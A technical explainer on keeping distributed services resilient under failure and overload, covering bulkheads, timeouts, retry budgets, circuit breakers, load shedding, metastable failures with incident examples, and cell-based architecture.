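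Suppose the shop allows at most 20 threads to wait for the reviews service, four times as many as product pages normally need. When the reviews service slows down, those 20 threads fill in about a fifth of a second. They complete only four product pages a second (20 threads / 5 seconds each), and the server rejects the other 96 immediately. The shop's other pages have the remaining 180 threads and need only 15. The server now fails 24 percent of requests instead of 61 percent, and all of the failures are product pages. If it shows those pages without reviews instead, customers get no errors.

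Netflix built bulkheads into Hystrix, a Java library it released in 2012. Hystrix usually gives each dependency its own small thread pool (InfoQ, 2012). Engineers can use Little's law to choose the pool's size. In Christensen's example, 30 calls a second at 0.2 seconds each need six threads, and four spare threads bring the pool to ten. He recommends a queue of no more than five to ten calls, because every queued call also blocks the thread handling the user's request. If the shop put a queue of 100 in front of its 20 threads, the reviews service could tie up 120 of the server's 200 threads.

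Handing work to a second thread adds delay. For one Netflix dependency with about 60 calls a second, Christensen measured no extra delay at the median, 3 milliseconds at the 90th percentile and 9 at the 99th. Netflix considered this acceptable for network calls but too slow for in-memory lookups. For those it used a semaphore, a counter of calls in progress, and refused new calls when the counter reached its limit. This adds almost no overhead, but the call runs on the caller's own thread, so the caller can't abandon it if it hangs.

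Connection pools can also serve as bulkheads. A program usually keeps a pool of open connections to a database and reuses them. Giving each database its own limited pool stops one slow database from taking every connection. The program also needs to limit how long a thread can wait for a free connection, or waiting threads will pile up.

Engineers can also divide resources by caller. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* suggests limiting each client to 25 percent of a server's threads, so that one client with slow requests can't block the others.

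A thread pool can't contain a fault that brings down the whole program, such as a memory leak. Red Hat's *It takes more than a circuit breaker to create a resilient application* (2017) argues that Nygard's bulkheads aren't limited to thread pools. Engineers can also use bulkheads to separate processes, machines or whole copies of a service.

Fixed limits also waste capacity and go out of date. Thirty pools of ten threads reserve 300 threads, most of them idle, and a limit that suited last year's traffic may be wrong today. Netflix no longer develops Hystrix, although it still considers the ideas sound. It says it now prefers limits that adjust to a program's measured performance, and uses the open-source library Resilience4j for new projects that need something like Hystrix. Thoughtworks (2019) called Resilience4j the default choice for Java, and noted that service meshes, which handle network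 traffic between programs, were taking over some of this work.

### Timeouts and deadlines

A timeout is the longest time a client will wait for a reply. It caps the time term in Little's law. Without a timeout, a call that never finishes holds its thread until somebody restarts the program.

Amazon bases its timeouts on measured response times, according to the Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*. A team first decides what share of good replies it is willing to lose, such as 0.1 percent, and then sets the timeout to the time within which the dependency sends 99.9 percent of its replies. If that timeout were 0.3 seconds for the reviews service, product pages could occupy only about 30 threads even if the service stopped replying.

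The method can go wrong when response times barely vary. If a typical reply takes 10 milliseconds and 99.9 percent arrive within 12, a slowdown of 3 milliseconds would make nearly every call time out. Amazon pads the timeout in such cases. It also allows extra time for clients that connect over the internet, because their network delays don't appear in the server's measurements.

A timeout may also cover more steps than engineers expect, or fewer. One Amazon system had a timeout of about 20 milliseconds, which worked except just after deployments. The timer included setting up a secure connection, which took longer than 20 milliseconds on a server that had just started. The team first raised the timeout, and later made each server open its connections before it received traffic. Other timeouts don't cover steps such as DNS lookup, so a call can hang there despite the timeout.

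Long timeouts can make most requests fail even when only a few are slow. In Google's example, a service has 1,000 threads and receives 1,000 requests a second. Each takes 0.1 seconds, so 100 threads are busy. Then 5 percent of requests, or 50 a second, stop completing, perhaps because part of a database is unavailable. With a timeout of 100 seconds, those requests need 5,000 threads, and 80.4 percent of all requests fail. With a one-second timeout, they would need only 50 threads, and the other 95 percent of requests would succeed.

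When calls form a chain, each server's deadline should reflect how much time the original caller has left. Google does this with deadline propagation, in which each server passes the remaining time to the next. Suppose server A gives a request 30 seconds and works on it for 7 before calling server B. It passes on a deadline of 23 seconds. B works for 4 seconds and passes 19 on to server C. Each server can check the remaining time before it starts a new step, and stop if there is none.

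If each server sets its own timeout instead, servers do work that nobody will use. Suppose A allows 10 seconds, and B takes 8 of them before calling C with a fresh timeout of 20. C takes the request off its queue 5 seconds later, with 15 seconds left on its timeout, although A timed out 3 seconds earlier. C is probably busy already, which makes the wasted work more harmful. Google also recommends sending cancellations down the chain, so that servers stop as soon as the caller no longer needs the result.

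### Retries

Many failures are brief or affect only one server, so retrying often works. If each attempt fails independently 1 percent of the time, all three attempts fail for only one request in a million, and retries add about 1 percent to the load. But when every attempt fails, making three attempts per request triples the load. It also triples the number of threads that the shop's product pages could occupy, from about 30 to 90.

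Retries multiply when several layers of a service make them. If a request passes through five layers of calls before it reaches a database, and each layer makes up to three attempts, one user action can cause 3⁵ = 243 database calls. These calls can arrive in quick succession if an overloaded database rejects queries immediately. If each call instead takes 0.3 seconds to time out, making all 243 in sequence would take about 73 seconds, and a deadline passed down the chain would stop most of them.

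Amazon therefore usually retries at only one layer. A retry near the top repeats all the work below it, whereas a retry near the bottom repeats little but can't help if the middle layers fail. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) tends to favour retrying near the top, and suggests at most one retry for services lower down.

Waiting between attempts gives the dependency time to recover. In exponential backoff, the wait doubles after each failure, up to a cap. Clients also need jitter, a random element in the wait, because clients that failed together would otherwise all return together. AWS's *Retry behavior* gives the formula that its client libraries use:

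delay = random(0, 1) × min(20 seconds, base × 2ʳ)

Here r is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the second and so on. The base is 50 milliseconds for a brief fault and one second when the service has told the client to slow down. If 1,000 clients hit a brief fault at the same moment, jitter spreads their first retries over 50 milliseconds, or about 20 per millisecond.

After the game Pokémon GO launched, players' phones retried at the same time and sent its servers huge spikes of traffic. High Scalability's *Pokémon GO on Google Cloud Load Balancing* reports that the game's developer, Niantic, curbed the spikes by adding jitter and capped exponential backoff.

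Amazon also adds jitter to scheduled jobs, many of which would otherwise start exactly on the minute or at midnight. Each machine uses the same delay every time, so any overload recurs in a regular pattern, which makes its cause easier to find.

Backoff delays retries but doesn't reduce their number. If 100 new requests arrive each second and each makes three attempts, a dependency that stays down for ten minutes still gets about 300 calls a second. Retries can keep an overload going after its original cause is gone.

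A retry budget limits the total number of retries. In Google's example, each program can make 60 retries a minute, after which it reports failures without retrying. Slides from a conference talk published by USENIX (2018) suggest limiting retries to 10 percent of outgoing requests. With that limit, 100 new requests a second would produce at most about 111 calls instead of 300.

AWS limits retries with a token bucket. Each client starts with 500 tokens and uses 14 for a retry after a brief fault, or 5 if the service has told it to slow down. If the retry succeeds, the client gets those tokens back. A request that succeeds the first time adds one token, up to the maximum of 500. In a complete outage, a client with a full bucket can therefore make 35 retries at 14 tokens each before it stops retrying. It still sends each new request once, so it notices when the service recovers. These token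 amounts became the default on 10 November 2026, although some of AWS's libraries may adopt them later. Until then, several libraries had no standard retry budget, according to AWS (2026).

Retrying is safe only if doing the operation twice has the same effect as doing it once, a property called idempotence. Reading a page or setting an address to a particular value is safe to repeat, but charging a card isn't. When a payment request times out, the client can't tell whether the payment failed or only the reply got lost. To make retries safe, the client usually gives each operation a unique identifier and sends it with every attempt. The server records the identifier together with the payment, and if it sees the identifier again, it returns the earlier result. AWS offers this for starting virtual machines, so that a retry doesn't leave a customer paying for two.

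Some errors aren't worth retrying, such as those caused by a malformed request, which will fail every time. But it isn't always clear whether a retry could succeed. A "not found" error may disappear a moment later, once a newly created record has reached every copy of the database.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is client-side logic that stops calling a failing dependency for a time, then tests whether it has recovered. It frees the caller from waiting for a reply that probably won't come, and it takes load off the dependency. Nygard's book usually gets the credit for this idea too. HubSpot's *Building a robust system using the circuit breaker pattern* describes it as having three states, whose names follow electrical usage, so "closed" means that calls go through:

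- **Closed.** The client makes calls normally and counts the failures. If there are too many, the breaker opens.
- **Open.** The client makes no calls. It immediately returns an error or a fallback, such as a product page without reviews.
- **Half-open.** After a set time, the client lets a trial call through. If it succeeds, the breaker closes, and if it fails, the breaker opens again.

By default, Hystrix opened a breaker when at least half of the calls in a ten-second window failed, provided there were at least 20. It then waited five seconds before making a trial call.

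The minimum number of calls prevents false alarms. Suppose a dependency normally fails 5 percent of calls at random. In a window of only two calls, there is nearly a 10 percent chance that at least one fails, which would be enough to open the breaker. With 20 calls, the chance that ten or more fail is about one in 90 million. Engineers at SoundCloud first measured failures over a set number of requests, but switched to a window of time because they found it hard to choose thresholds that suited both busy and quiet services.

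For each call, Hystrix checked whether the circuit breaker was open, then whether the bulkhead's pool had room, and then ran the call with a timeout. If the breaker was open, the pool was full, or the call failed or timed out, Hystrix used a fallback. Netflix advised that fallbacks should come from memory and make no network calls, since a network call could hang too. The company tested this arrangement by deliberately slowing down several dependencies in production. Christensen reports that no users lost access to Netflix during the test, and that everything recovered within seconds of its end.

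Amazon is more sceptical of circuit breakers. A breaker gives a service a second, very different way of behaving, which engineers rarely see until there is trouble. Breakers can also slow recovery. For example, a dependency that has restarted with empty caches might handle only half its normal traffic. A trial call succeeds, the breaker closes, all the traffic returns, and the dependency fails again.

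### When only one partition has failed

Marc Brooker, an Amazon engineer, raises a more basic objection in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (2022). Large databases divide their data into partitions, also called shards, and usually only some of them fail. His example is a database that stores people by name, with one partition for A to H, another for I to R and a third for S to Z. A conference for people called Aaron overloads the first partition. The client has one breaker for the whole database, so it has to treat the database as either up or down, even though only one partition is overloaded.

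Either answer can be wrong. Suppose the conference pushes A to H up to 60 percent of all requests, and 90 percent of those fail. The overall failure rate is then 54 percent, which opens a breaker set at 50 percent. The client stops calling the database, so the 40 percent of requests for other names, which were working, now fail too. If A to H received only 40 percent of requests, the overall failure rate would be 36 percent, and the breaker would stay closed and do nothing. The same thing happens when a service consists of separate cells and one of them fails. Engineers build cells to keep a failure partial, but when the breaker opens it also blocks requests to the healthy cells.

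One solution is a separate breaker for each partition, which works well when the client chooses the partition itself. In HubSpot's example, a web server connects to one database for some users and a second database for others, so it can stop calling one and keep using the other. But many services hide their partitions from clients and move data between partitions, and Brooker thinks clients mostly shouldn't know such details. Small partitions also get too few calls for a breaker to detect failure reliably. If a client spreads 100 calls a second across 1,000 partitions, each gets about one call in ten seconds, far below Hystrix's minimum of 20.

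*Circuit Breakers Are Not Enough* lists two further designs. In the first, the server reports which part of it is overloaded, and the client stops only the calls that go there. This is probably the best of the finer-grained designs because the server has the information, but a server that has hung can't report anything. In the second, the client uses past calls to predict which new ones are likely to fail. This needs plenty of traffic, and the predictions will sometimes be wrong.

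A simpler approach is to let the breaker stop only retries. Every request still gets one attempt, so Jane and Tracy can reach their partitions while A to H is down. *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (Brooker, 2022) compared this with a token bucket in a simulation of 100 clients calling a service that failed at random. Both added little load when failures were common and hid most failures when they were rare. The breakers started to open at about half the intended failure rate, because each client saw only its own small sample of calls.

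The number of clients mattered a lot. When Brooker divided the same traffic among 1,000 clients, the circuit breakers opened too early and the clients behaved almost as if they had no retries. With token buckets, the clients kept retrying because each one started with a full bucket and made too few calls to empty it. This is a weakness for services made up of many short-lived programs. The simulation left out overload, so it can't show which method helps an overloaded service recover faster.

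A token bucket can also let one partition affect the others, though less severely. AWS says that its bucket starts to drain when more than about 22 percent of requests fail. That figure fits cases where each attempt fails independently. If one partition is down, the same requests fail every time, and each uses 28 tokens for its two retries. It takes 28 successful requests to replace those tokens, so the bucket drains once more than one request in 29, or 3.4 percent, goes to the broken partition. Requests to healthy partitions then lose their retries but still get a first attempt.

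AWS also offers an "adaptive" mode that can delay first attempts. AWS warns customers not to use it in a client that calls several resources, because trouble with one slows requests to all of them. This is a milder form of Brooker's objection.

### When timing is unreliable

Timeouts and circuit breakers both treat a late reply as a sign of failure. Pat Helland, who has built distributed systems since 1978, argued in *Queue* magazine in 2021 that this sign has become less reliable. When a company owned its servers and had a lightly loaded network to itself, a healthy machine almost always answered a health check promptly, so it was nearly always right to remove one that didn't. In a cloud, programs share processors and networks with other customers' programs, so a healthy server may answer late and be mistaken for a failed one. A gray failure causes the opposite mistake, because a server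 working at less than 1 percent of its normal speed may still answer health checks in time.

Shortening the timeout removes more healthy servers, which leaves more work for the rest, while lengthening it leaves slow servers in place. Delays also accumulate when one service with timeouts and retries depends on another.

Helland therefore prefers designs that don't need to judge each server's health quickly and correctly. If several servers hold copies of a product catalogue, a client that gets no prompt reply from one can ask another, and a slightly out-of-date copy does no harm. When writing data, a system can send each record to several servers and continue once enough have confirmed it. If each of six servers is independently slow 1 percent of the time, waiting for all six would delay about 5.9 percent of writes, but waiting for any four would delay only about 0.002 percent.

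Asking a second server before the first has failed is still a kind of retry, so it adds load and needs a budget too. Some systems can't avoid deciding whether a server has failed. HDFS, a widely used system for storing large files, has a primary server that decides where data goes, and two primaries at once could corrupt the files. If the primary doesn't respond, the system has to make sure it has really stopped before another takes over, however long that takes.

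## Rate limiting, load shedding and backpressure

Timeouts, circuit breakers and bulkheads mostly protect a program from the services it calls. A service also needs protection from its callers, which can send more requests than it can handle. The service can cap how many requests each caller makes in a given time (rate limiting), reject some requests under overload so that it can serve the rest (load shedding), or signal its callers to slow down (backpressure).

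### Why an overloaded server does less useful work

Suppose a server handles 100 requests a second in order of arrival, and its clients give up after one second. If 110 requests arrive each second, the queue grows by 10 a second. After 10 seconds it holds 100 requests, and a new request waits one second before the server starts on it. From then on, every client has given up before its reply arrives. The server still completes 100 requests a second, but its goodput, the rate at which it completes requests in time to be useful to the caller, is zero. Brooker calls this state "working, but broken" in *Metastability and Distributed Systems*.

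The service also stays useless for a while after the surge ends. After a minute, the queue holds 600 requests. If traffic then falls to 90 requests a second, the queue shrinks by only 10 a second and takes another 50 seconds to fall back to 100. One minute of traffic 10 percent above the limit therefore makes the service useless for about 100 seconds, even if no client retries.

The server would do much better if it refused the excess at once. If its queue held only 50 requests, none would wait more than half a second. The server would reject 10 requests a second and serve the other 100 on time.

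Rejecting a request takes work, though. If it takes a tenth of the work of serving one, this server can serve 89 requests a second when 200 arrive, and none when 1,000 arrive. A load balancer or gateway has to stop a large surge before it reaches the server.

### Token buckets

The usual way to limit a caller's rate is a token bucket. The bucket holds at most B tokens and gains r tokens a second. Each request uses one token, and the limiter refuses a request that finds the bucket empty:

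tokens = min(B, tokens at last request + r × seconds since then)

With B = 20 and r = 10, a caller that has been idle for a while might fare like this:

| Time | Tokens available | Requests sent | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.5 s | 5 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 s | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 s | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

At 3 seconds the caller would have 23 tokens, but the bucket holds only 20. Over any period of T seconds, the limiter accepts at most B + rT requests, here 620 in a minute. The caller can send short bursts but can't exceed 10 requests a second for long. If it sends 15 a second, it empties the bucket in four seconds, and the limiter then refuses one request in three. (The retry budgets in AWS's client libraries also use token buckets, but there successful requests refill the bucket.)

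A token bucket usually sits at the entrance to a service, with one bucket per customer. It rejects requests from a customer who exceeds the allowance, without affecting other customers. Because it ignores how busy the server is, it rejects these requests even when the server is idle. Worse, it can admit more requests than the server can handle. If 200 customers may each send 10 requests a second, together they can send 2,000 a second without exceeding their limits, and few companies buy enough machines for that.

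Counting requests also doesn't account for how much work each one takes. On 30 September 2026, Azure's network gateways overloaded a control plane that already had throttling. An earlier change had made each configuration operation slower, and Microsoft found that the throttling did not protect critical work well enough. The company expects to finish improving it in June 2027. Rate limiters can partly account for differences in work by deducting more tokens for requests that take more work.

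A web service normally returns the code 429, "too many requests", to a caller that has exceeded its limit. Other failures should have a different code, because the caller needs to react differently. In one incident, an internal service at OpenAI used up shared capacity by repeatedly opening connections, and users of Codex, the company's coding tool, wrongly received 429s. Someone who gets a 429 will probably send fewer requests or ask for a higher limit, neither of which would have helped in this case.

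### Limits that adapt to the server

A concurrency limit caps the number of requests in progress instead of their rate. It allows for expensive requests automatically, because a request that takes ten times as long holds its place ten times as long. An adaptive limit also adjusts itself. One common rule is:

new limit = old limit × (normal response time / current response time) + allowance for a short queue

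Suppose a server can work on 20 requests at once and each takes 50 milliseconds, so it completes 400 a second. If it admits 40 at once, each takes 100 milliseconds. With an allowance of four, the rule gives 40 × 50/100 + 4 = 24. At 24, requests take 60 milliseconds and the rule gives 24 again, so the limit stays there. If the server then loses half its processors, response times rise to 120 milliseconds and the limit falls to 14. Nobody has to foresee the fault or choose a number for it, which is probably why Netflix came to prefer such limits to fixed thread pools.

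The rule depends on knowing the normal response time. Suppose a new version of the program needs 75 milliseconds for each request even without congestion. The server can still work on 20 requests at once, but the rule treats the extra time as congestion and lowers the limit to 12, leaving 40 percent of the server's capacity unused. Programs therefore remeasure the normal time periodically, but if they do so during an overload, they will record the slower response time as normal.

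A concurrency limit acts inside the server and refuses any request that arrives when the server is full. A customer who sends one request may therefore have it refused because another customer sent thousands. Services often add token buckets to protect customers from each other, and keep the concurrency limit to protect the server from their combined load.

### Choosing which requests to refuse

Suppose a shop's server can handle 1,000 requests a second and gets 1,500, of which 300 are for checkout, 500 are for browsing and 700 come from background jobs. If it refuses a third of all requests at random, a checkout that needs five successful requests has a 13 percent chance of going through, or (2/3)⁵. If it sheds load by priority instead, it can serve all the checkout and browsing requests and 200 of the background ones. The 500 it refuses all come from background jobs, most of which can run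 later.

Each request has to pass its priority label on to the requests it triggers. Otherwise, a payment that depends on a request labelled "background" will fail along with the background jobs. Brooker likes priorities where a team can set them but thinks many teams can't, either because their services depend on each other in ways that give no clear order or because the business won't accept the order. Ranking a checkout above a nightly report is much easier than telling one paying customer that another comes first.

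Even without priorities, a server can keep failures from affecting every customer. It can hash each customer's identifier, as feature flags do, and refuse every request from the same third of customers for a few minutes. Two thirds of customers can then complete a checkout, compared with 13 percent if the server refuses requests at random.

### Short queues and newest-first queues

If a queue is longer than the server can clear within the client's timeout, the extra places only hold requests that will fail. For a server that handles 100 requests a second and a client timeout of one second, the limit is 100 requests, and a sensible setting is lower because the work itself takes time. A short queue refuses the latest arrivals when it is full, including some that the server could have handled. If the queue has room for 50, a sudden burst of 80 loses about 30 requests that the server could have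 completed within a second.

Another approach is to serve the newest request first. When 110 requests arrive each second, this server answers about 100 of them almost immediately, and the rest wait in the queue until they time out. This fails the clients who have waited longest, but they are also the most likely to have given up. The server should discard requests whose deadlines have passed, or it will process them once the surge ends. Newest-first is unsuitable when requests must be handled in order, such as two successive changes to the same address.

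Some teams normally serve requests in arrival order and switch to newest-first under overload. Brooker distrusts changes of policy during overload, because a system with two modes is hard to reason about. Always serving the newest request first is simpler, and the order hardly matters when the queue is nearly empty.

### Backpressure

Suppose a program reads 500 log records a second from a file and passes them to another program that can process only 300. A queue between them with room for 3,000 records fills in 15 seconds. After that, the reader must wait for a free place before adding each record, so it slows to 300 a second. The job takes longer, but no records are lost. The internet's main transport protocol, TCP, works in much the same way, since the receiver regularly reports to the sender how much free space it has left.

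Backpressure makes the source of the work wait instead of refusing requests, so it only works if the source can wait. Work read from a file can wait, but a million people opening an app at the same moment don't know to wait when a database is full. Each program in the chain can signal its own caller to slow down, but the program that serves the public has to start refusing requests.

Waiting callers also hold threads and connections, so a badly designed backpressure signal spreads the slowdown it is meant to control. In Perrow's terms, backpressure deliberately tightens the coupling between components, whereas load shedding loosens it, because the caller gets a quick error and can carry on with something else. Backpressure is a good choice inside a data pipeline, but when a customer is waiting for a web page, it is usually better to refuse the request quickly or leave out an optional part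 of the page, such as reviews.

### When the overload feeds itself

In the earlier example, the overloaded server's queue eventually cleared because no client retried. If clients retry, the queue may never clear. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for a degraded state that a feedback loop sustains after the original trigger is gone.

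Suppose a database handles 300 queries a second, and the application retries each failed query once. At 280 queries a second, everything works. Then a network fault stops all queries for ten seconds. Every query fails and the application repeats it, so the database now faces 560 queries a second. When the network recovers, the database can't keep up, and the application treats its late replies as failures and retries those queries too. The database stays overloaded, although users are making no more requests than before the fault.

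The system will recover only if new queries fall below 150 a second, because the total then stays below 300 even if every query is retried. Below 150, it is stable and recovers from any temporary shock on its own. Between 150 and 300, it is vulnerable and works only until a large enough shock puts it into the metastable state, where it stays until somebody reduces the load or breaks the loop.

Cutting the load to just below 150 new queries a second clears the backlog slowly. At 140, the database reduces its backlog by only 20 queries a second, so clearing 6,000 old queries could take five minutes. At 100, it would take one minute.

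Later work generalised the threshold:

stable load = normal capacity / (largest growth in load × largest loss of capacity)

The first factor in the denominator is 2 here because each query can become two, and the second is 1 because the database doesn't slow down, so the threshold is 300 / (2 × 1) = 150. The threshold would be 75 if overload also halved the database's speed, and no load would be safe if clients retried without limit.

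Bronson and colleagues regard the loop, rather than the trigger, as the root cause, because many different triggers can start the same loop. They also say the loop often comes from a feature meant to make the system faster or more reliable, such as retries or a cache. Brooker agrees with both points but criticises the paper for overstating its novelty. He says people in control engineering, health care and operations research have long known about such states, and that he gave a talk on part of the problem in 2019 under the name "bistability". Engineers also had older names for particular cases, including retry storms and death spirals. His criticism is fair, though a common name made it easier to see that these outages had the same structure and to count them.

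### Metastable failures in public incident reports

In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (not the team that described gray failure) searched hundreds of public incident reports from large cloud companies and smaller organisations. They looked for temporary triggers, effects that amplified the work and outlasted the trigger, and typical repairs such as heavy load shedding. They found 21 cases, though some are only plausible, because the reports lacked detail, and described a 22nd at Twitter from inside knowledge.

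Engineers' errors (such as a faulty configuration) and latent bugs made up about 45 percent of the triggers. Load spikes contributed to about 35 percent of the incidents, and 45 percent of the incidents had more than one trigger. Retries were the most common sustaining effect, occurring in more than half of the incidents. Others included resource-intensive error handling, lock contention and servers that kept electing new leaders. The outages lasted from about ten minutes to more than three days, most commonly 4 to 10 hours. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable.

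These figures cover failures bad enough for a public report, so they can't show how often milder ones occur. Huang and colleagues found that engineers had shed load in more than 55 percent of cases, but load shedding was one of the signs the researchers had searched for, which would raise that share. Retries may also be overrepresented, because they are easier to recognise in a short report than a subtle loop between two programs.

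The Twitter case shows such a subtle loop. Java programs regularly pause for garbage collection, which frees memory they no longer need. During a load test on a busy day, more requests than usual piled up in one service. They filled its memory, garbage collection took longer, requests slowed down, and more of them piled up. Engineers began shedding load 35 minutes after the peak. Even when the load was more than 20 percent below its pre-peak level, the queue was still over 50 percent longer and the success rate was still falling, and only a restart fixed the problem.

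Huang and colleagues also reproduced these failures in the laboratory. In one experiment they sent a replicated database about 6,200 requests a second and let the client retry up to four times. They cut the main server's processor time by 80 percent for ten seconds. Goodput fell by about 90 percent, to 600 requests a second, and stayed there for the rest of the run, even after they restored the processor time. The database recovered when they cut processor time by 78 percent instead of 80, ended the cut after nine seconds instead of ten, or reduced the load by about 30 percent. A team that tests only one size of shock could easily conclude that a system is safe when a slightly larger shock would bring it down.

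In a second experiment, the application cached database results only if they arrived before a timeout. After the cache lost its most popular entries, the database became overloaded, replies came too late to refill the cache, and the database stayed overloaded. Raising the timeout from one second to two made the system less vulnerable. But short timeouts are usually chosen to free the caller's threads quickly, so a team has to weigh the risk of tying up threads against the risk of a cache that can't refill.

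### Predicting the next one

Since small differences in load or timing decide the outcome, load tests alone are an inefficient way to find these states. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes tools that AWS uses to narrow the search. A mathematical model estimates within seconds which settings look dangerous. A simulator then checks them in minutes, and an emulator on real cloud machines takes hours. Finally, engineers run a stress test on the actual service. Isaacs and colleagues say that the earlier steps have little practical value without the stress test.

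In one simulation, a server can handle 10 requests a second. Its client normally sends 5 a second, waits five seconds for each reply and retries up to five times. The client sends 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returns to 5. The server never recovers in the remaining 30 minutes if its queue can hold 150 requests, but it does recover if the queue can hold only 35. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, three times as long as the client waits, so replies arrive too late to be used, whereas a full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds.

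The model is approximate. After the surge, retries made up a 20 percent larger share of requests in the emulator than in the simulator, and Isaacs and colleagues were still looking for the reason.

In *Modeling Metastability*, Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues (2025) aim to define metastability in general, and their model is small enough to work through by hand. A server handles three requests per round. If more than four are waiting, some time out, and clients send up to three copies per round. A burst of nine requests clears within a few rounds. After a burst of ten, seven are still waiting at the end of the first round. In every later round the server handles three requests and three copies arrive, so seven are always waiting, even if nobody sends a new request.

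The paper also proves that this can't happen without a feedback loop. If no quantity in the system depends on its own earlier values, the output depends only on a fixed number of recent inputs, so the effect of any shock disappears after that many rounds. An ordinary queue has a feedback loop, because its length depends on its earlier length, but it still empties. Finding a loop therefore shows engineers where to look but doesn't prove that there is a problem.

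*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, June 2026) traces these failures to loops between components that are each stabilizing on their own, meaning that each returns to a good state if the others behave well. A server clears its queue if requests arrive slowly enough, and a client clears its list of unanswered requests if replies arrive fast enough. After a shock, however, the client sends retries to recover, and these lengthen the server's queue. The server then spends its time answering retries of requests it has already answered, which doesn't shorten the client's list. This analysis gives a formal basis to Dulac and colleagues' point about working parts.

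The theory also covers failures that don't look like overload. A gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users had a program that kept a minimum number of servers active. After some servers crashed, the rest became so busy that they missed their regular signals to this program. The program treated them as failed, put them to sleep and woke others. Waking a server took longer than putting one to sleep, so the few that remained active became overloaded too. The number of active servers went up and down indefinitely, even after the crashed ones had returned. The proposed remedy is to delay each sleep command until the replacements are awake. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that this works in a simplified model, where overload ends once enough servers are active, and they call their method a modest first step towards production use.

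They also argue that shedding client load is a poor remedy because the real problem is the order in which the system does its work. In their model, the system escapes the retry storm if the server handles new requests before retries, or if clients wait longer and longer between retries. Both ideas are good, but the first works only if the server can recognise a retry and hasn't refused the original request, because otherwise the retry is the only copy left. The second works only if the waits keep growing, and real client libraries usually cap them.

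### Azure OpenAI, May and September 2026

On 29 May 2026, retry traffic brought back a fault that engineers had apparently fixed in Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft's customers use OpenAI's models. From 09:39 UTC, requests failed or slowed down in several regions because a load-balancing backend had run short of memory. At 12:17 engineers disabled the component causing the instability, and the service began to recover.

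The problem had returned by 14:40. According to Microsoft's preliminary account, a trusted internal service without sufficient rate limiting had suddenly sent a large number of retries, and the backend did not automatically add capacity to handle them. At 16:30 engineers identified the source and moved it to an isolated backend cluster, and customers had full service again at 17:05. The incident affected users of Microsoft's Copilot assistant for about three hours, according to status messages in Pingoru's *Microsoft incident · via Microsoft Copilot* (2026).

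Moving the caller was a clever repair because the internal service could then keep retrying and overload only its own cluster. A token bucket for that caller would probably have prevented the relapse, and a company's own programs need limits as much as its customers do. It is less certain that this was a metastable failure, because Microsoft's account doesn't cover what set off the retries or whether backend failures kept them going.

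An outage of the same service in Sweden on 29 September fits the definition better. An update cleared some caches at the busiest time of day, and traffic to a backend rose to about 20 times its normal level. The backend ran out of network connections. Its health check required a connection to the database, so the servers failed the check and restarted, which left fewer servers to handle the same requests and their retries. Engineers added servers, processors and memory without much effect. Service recovered only after they broke the loop of failed checks and restarts by changing the health check at 15:40, more than five and a half hours after the trouble began. They didn't identify the update as the trigger until 16:30.

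### The price of staying below the threshold

The sure way to avoid a metastable failure is to keep load below the stable threshold, but this leaves much of a system's capacity idle. The database that handles 300 queries a second would have to run at less than 150, with half its capacity idle. The server in Isaacs and colleagues' example can receive six attempts for each request, so its threshold is 10/6, or about 1.7 requests a second, and five sixths of its capacity would be idle.

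Caches make it even more expensive to keep enough spare capacity. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that handles 300 queries a second behind a cache that answers 90 percent of requests. Together they can serve 3,000 requests a second, but if the cache fails, the database faces ten times the load it can handle. Few companies would buy ten databases to guard against that, so operators choose to run in the vulnerable region all the time. This can be a reasonable choice, but they rarely know how large a shock the system could survive. Some operators do pay for spare capacity. One Cassandra database cluster ran at 10 to 30 percent of its capacity and recovered by itself from a severe surge once the trigger had gone.

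Raising the threshold is often more efficient. A retry budget that limits retries to 10 percent of new queries raises the database's threshold from 150 to 300/1.1, or about 273, so only 9 percent of its capacity has to stay idle.

Prompt refusal can help even more. Suppose the database faces 560 queries a second after the shock but immediately rejects any it can't answer in time. The 300 answers it gives each second are now useful, so nobody repeats those queries. With 280 new queries a second, the total falls from 560 to 410, 355, 323, 300 and then 280 in successive rounds of retries. The database recovers at its normal load because it completes more useful work than arrives. This assumes that rejecting a query takes very little of the database's capacity and that retries are the only feedback loop. Prompt refusal wouldn't have saved the Twitter service if waiting requests had already filled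 its memory.

Brooker observes that adding retries lowers the error rate a team sees in its weekly review but makes a small outage more likely to turn into a lasting one. A longer queue has a similar effect, because it refuses fewer requests on an ordinary day. Teams that judge these settings only by ordinary days will keep making lasting outages more likely.

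## Cells and shuffle sharding

Cells are independent copies of a service, each handling a fixed share of its users. They limit how many users can be harmed by a bad release or a request that crashes every server it reaches. Retry budgets and refusing requests promptly make a lasting overload less likely, but they do little against these faults. Cells divide the whole service, including its databases, whereas thread pools divide the resources inside one program.

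A company can split its service into cells without adding many machines. If it has 30 servers, it can put ten in each of three cells and add a small layer that sends each request to the right cell.

### The parts of a cell-based service

Suppose a company runs online shops for 20,000 merchants and divides its service into ten cells. Each cell has its own load balancer, web servers and database, and serves about 2,000 merchants. If one cell fails, about 10 percent of the shops go offline and the rest keep running.

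The partition key determines which cell handles a request. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023) recommends a key that appears in most requests and matches how the work naturally divides. The merchant's identifier is a good choice here because a shopper usually visits one shop at a time. A search across all the shops doesn't fit this division because it needs results from every cell.

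The router reads the key, looks up the cell and forwards the request. It should do nothing else, because every request passes through it and a fault there can affect all the merchants. The control plane creates cells, assigns new merchants to them, moves merchants between them and keeps the router's map up to date.

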